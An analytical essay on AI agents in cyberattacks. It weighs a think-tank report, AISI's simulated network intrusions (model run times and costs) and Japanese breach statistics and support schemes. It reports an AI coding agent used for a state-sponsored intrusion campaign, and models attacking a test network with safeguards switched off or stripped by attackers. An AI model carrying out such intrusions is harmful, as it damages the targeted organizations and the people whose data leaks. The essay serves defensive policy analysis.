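Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that detecting AI agents should become a strategic priority. They expect agents to shorten nearly every phase of an attack, so that defences relying on human analysis "may soon be rendered ineffective". They cite a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations, and AI did 80 to 90% of the work. They also cite the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest 25% of attacks in 2025 copied data out four times as fast as a year earlier.

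Their most interesting argument is that defenders can't rely on one patch to stop an agent that changes its approach at each step. Older automated attacks, such as worms, follow the same steps on every machine, so one patch can stop all the copies.

The 12 recommendations in their report support only part of the third view. They cover identifying agents, detecting attacks, using AI to sort alerts, and sharing information between organizations, but not letting software isolate companies' machines on its own.

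The NCSC said current attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, whereas Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to stay below the thresholds that trigger alarms. Both could be right at different times, since the NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier.

The NCSC is more sceptical about automatic response. Martin reported that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warned that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders, unlike attackers, have to worry about false alarms.

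AISI's tests give some idea of how long an attack takes without human help. In April 2026, two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed a simulated intrusion of 32 steps from start to finish. AISI stressed that the simulated network was small and weakly defended. On the much harder Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The five hours in Constantin's title is far below either median.)

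A team's chance of stopping a 15-hour attack depends largely on whether someone is on duty. A 15.4-hour attack that began at 5 p.m. would end at 8:24 the next morning, just before the office opened. A 42.6-hour attack that began at 5 p.m. on a Friday would end on Sunday morning. A night-shift analyst who spent an hour on each alert would have time to intervene in either attack, provided an early step set off an alert. The PaperCut campaign left no such time. Human response may therefore be fast enough inside a well-protected network but too slow to protect an exposed server with a known flaw, which is a good reason to remove or patch the exposed server first.

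These times come from a simulation, and times on real networks can be longer or shorter. Zorz reported most of the conditions in the first column of the table. The other two columns are inferences.

| Zero Energy | A well-run company | A real attacker's task would be |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody investigated alerts | Staff or a hired service investigate them | Harder |
| Credential Guard was off | It is often on | Harder |
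| Patches dated from before September | Most patches are recent | Harder |
| A router mistake gave the models a head start | Other mistakes are likely | Harder or easier |
| There were no users | Staff open emails and reuse passwords | Easier |
| There were no leftover old systems | There are usually some | Easier |
| Everything was on site | Many systems are in the cloud | Harder or easier |
| The models' safeguards were off | Commercial models have them on; attackers can often remove them from models they run themselves | Harder with commercial models |

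The test in the first row matters most for this dispute. Nobody was watching the network, so the test can't show that people are too slow. It does count somewhat against the third view, because the two newer models succeeded even though the network's computers had automatic protection software. That software is only one kind of automatic defence, and a product that isolated machines quickly might have done better.

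AISI or a similar body could settle much of this by testing the same network three times, once with analysts, once with automatic containment, and once with both. It would need to count how many attacks each defence stopped and how often each one cut off harmless work, because a defence that isolates everything would look excellent if only stopped attacks were counted.

### Can smaller organizations do the work?

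The privacy regulator's figures show how quickly the problem grew in Japan. The Personal Information Protection Commission counted these reports of leaks through unauthorized access in 2026:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day | Affecting 100,000 people or fewer | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 151 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 149 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 162 | 15 |
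| July | 212 | 6.8 | 197 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 205 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 229 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 588 | 197 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The 830 reports don't equal 830 break-ins, because a company and the contractor it gives personal data to may both report the same incident. The count also includes suspected leaks and leaves out reports that go through other ministries, such as those from banks and telecoms companies. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's table doesn't record whether AI was involved.

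Of the 633 October reports with a known number of people affected, 93% involved 100,000 or fewer. Most of these breaches were therefore modest in size, but this doesn't mean that small organizations were the main victims. A large company can lose a list of 5,000 names, and a small online shop may hold data on more people than a large factory does.

Smaller companies also depend on suppliers they can't inspect. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports an MM Research Institute survey of breaches at cloud services that companies use for tasks such as sending email and analysing customers. There were fewer than 10 a month until the summer, but 52 in November, out of 237 breaches overall. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, more than the number of reports the commission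 received from April to mid-October. A client could have lost data in this attack even if it had changed every password in its own office.

The three views require very different amounts of staffing. One person can remove default passwords and unused systems during office hours. Patching within hours requires someone on call at night. Watching alerts around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A company with 20 employees can't do that. It could share a monitoring service, and if six analysts served 60 companies, each company would in effect pay for a tenth of an analyst. But as the KARTE attack showed, a shared supplier can also be a weakness for all the companies that use it.

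Trend Micro's programme of up to ¥10 billion could pay for some of this. EconoTimes' *Trend Micro Proposes Up to ¥10 Billion in Cybersecurity Credits for Japan* (2026) reported that the programme offers credits for the company's own Vision One platform, along with technical support. On the day of the announcement, Trend Micro had not said who would qualify or how much each organization would get. If the full amount were shared equally, each company would receive ¥1 million in credits if 10,000 took part, or ¥100,000 if 100,000 did. Mimura's *トレンドマイクロ、国内企業に最大100億円相当のセキュリティ支援* (2026) listed a 60-day free trial for smaller companies. A company that started on the first day would have to pay or stop in mid-December. Sixty days is long enough to find and close old openings, but a company that relies on the software to monitor its network would still need it after the trial.

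Companies can also get checks through their insurer. From 1 December, Sompo Japan offers its cyber insurance customers a service that looks for systems exposed to the internet, according to クラウド Watch's *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (2026). TrendAI is a partner in this service too. Sompo Japan has a sensible motive, since it pays when a customer suffers a breach. But the service reaches only companies that already buy cyber insurance, and someone still has to fix the problems it finds.

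The Japanese government has its own ¥10 billion, separate from Trend Micro's. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered an emergency package on 26 October, and the government adopted it on 6 November. A developer who writes as Jxck (2026), in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身*, broke down the spending:

- ¥4.1 billion for police equipment
- ¥3.8 billion for the security of the Digital Agency's systems
- ¥2 billion for using AI to check important government systems for vulnerabilities

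All of it goes to public bodies, while companies get other kinds of help. Jxck described a government website that is partly a list of contacts for victims, and summed up the package's first part as doing the obvious things properly, including deleting personal data no longer needed. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reported that the package also includes cyber rescue teams. The teams could be very useful to a small company with no security staff, if they can reach it soon enough and don't spend all their time on large companies.

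Elsewhere in the region, official help can be just a warning. ThaiCERT warned Thai organizations about PaperCut within a day or so of the first patch, but someone at each organization still had to act on the warning. In June, Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) reported that Japan's draft revision of its national AI plan called for more cooperation with Southeast Asian countries and continued alerts to operators of critical infrastructure. Neither the Thai warning nor the Japanese draft gives a small importer in Manila or Hanoi much practical help.

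To settle this dispute, governments would need to know how many small companies have anyone responsible for security. The regulator could also sort its reports by number of employees. A more direct test would be to give several hundred small companies the same short list of checks, send an expert to half of them, and scan both groups from outside a month later. If the companies without an expert did nearly as well as the others, they mainly needed clear instructions; if not, they needed skilled people more than further advice.

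### How far can three exposed servers stand for the whole threat?

TrendAI's three cases all involve attackers who left their own servers open, and these attackers may differ from the rest. An operator who forgets to secure a server may also prefer easy targets and simple methods. The finding that attackers look for poorly secured systems could therefore partly reflect which attackers TrendAI was able to observe.

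The effect can be strong. Suppose 60 of 100 operators are careless and the other 40 are careful, and researchers find 10% of the careless operators' servers but only 1% of the careful ones'. On average they would find 6 careless operators and 0.4 careful ones, so about 94% of the operators they study would be careless, compared with 60% of all operators.

Having only three cases adds to the problem. If researchers could pick three operators at random from this population, all three would be careless about 22% of the time. When researchers can study only the servers they find, all three are careless about 82% of the time. They would therefore expect to see three simple attacks even if 40% of attackers were much more capable, so TrendAI's cases can't rule out a large group of careful operators.

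The real difference between the groups may be smaller, because people who are skilled at breaking into networks can still neglect their own servers. The operator in TrendAI's Case C was experienced and had orderly working habits, yet left a setup open.

Other evidence agrees with TrendAI's, but this helps only if that evidence could cover attackers TrendAI would miss. NorForge's has the same gap, because its researchers also read the instructions of criminals who had left their tool unsecured. GMO's is better, since it had traces from victims' logs before it examined an attack server. The NCSC's statement draws on incidents that organizations reported, so it doesn't depend on attackers leaving servers open. But victims can report only what they notice, and noisy attacks are easier to notice. All of these sources could miss a quiet attacker with a secured server.

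Yutaka Sejiyama of the Macnica Security Research Center counted 25 publicly disclosed leaks in Japan by 9 October, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. That is about 2.8 a day, while the privacy regulator was receiving about 52 reports a day. The two counts follow different rules, but the gap suggests that public reports also leave out most of what happens. Sejiyama had no doubt that attackers were using AI extensively, though he was judging "from the circumstances".

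None of this undermines what TrendAI found on the servers. Owners should still change default passwords, whether or not Case B is typical. The selection effect matters more for deciding what can wait. A company that puts off detection and backups because it believes attackers use only simple methods is relying on the weakest part of the evidence.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that policymakers lack an empirical basis for assessing the threat. They recommend agent honeypots, which are decoy systems designed to attract AI agents and record how they work. These would detect attackers who keep their own servers secure, but not those who target one company directly. The best evidence about that second group would come from victims. Investigators could examine a random sample of the breaches reported to the regulator and publish how each attacker got in. The sample would include both careful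 and careless attackers, but only where the victim had noticed the breach.
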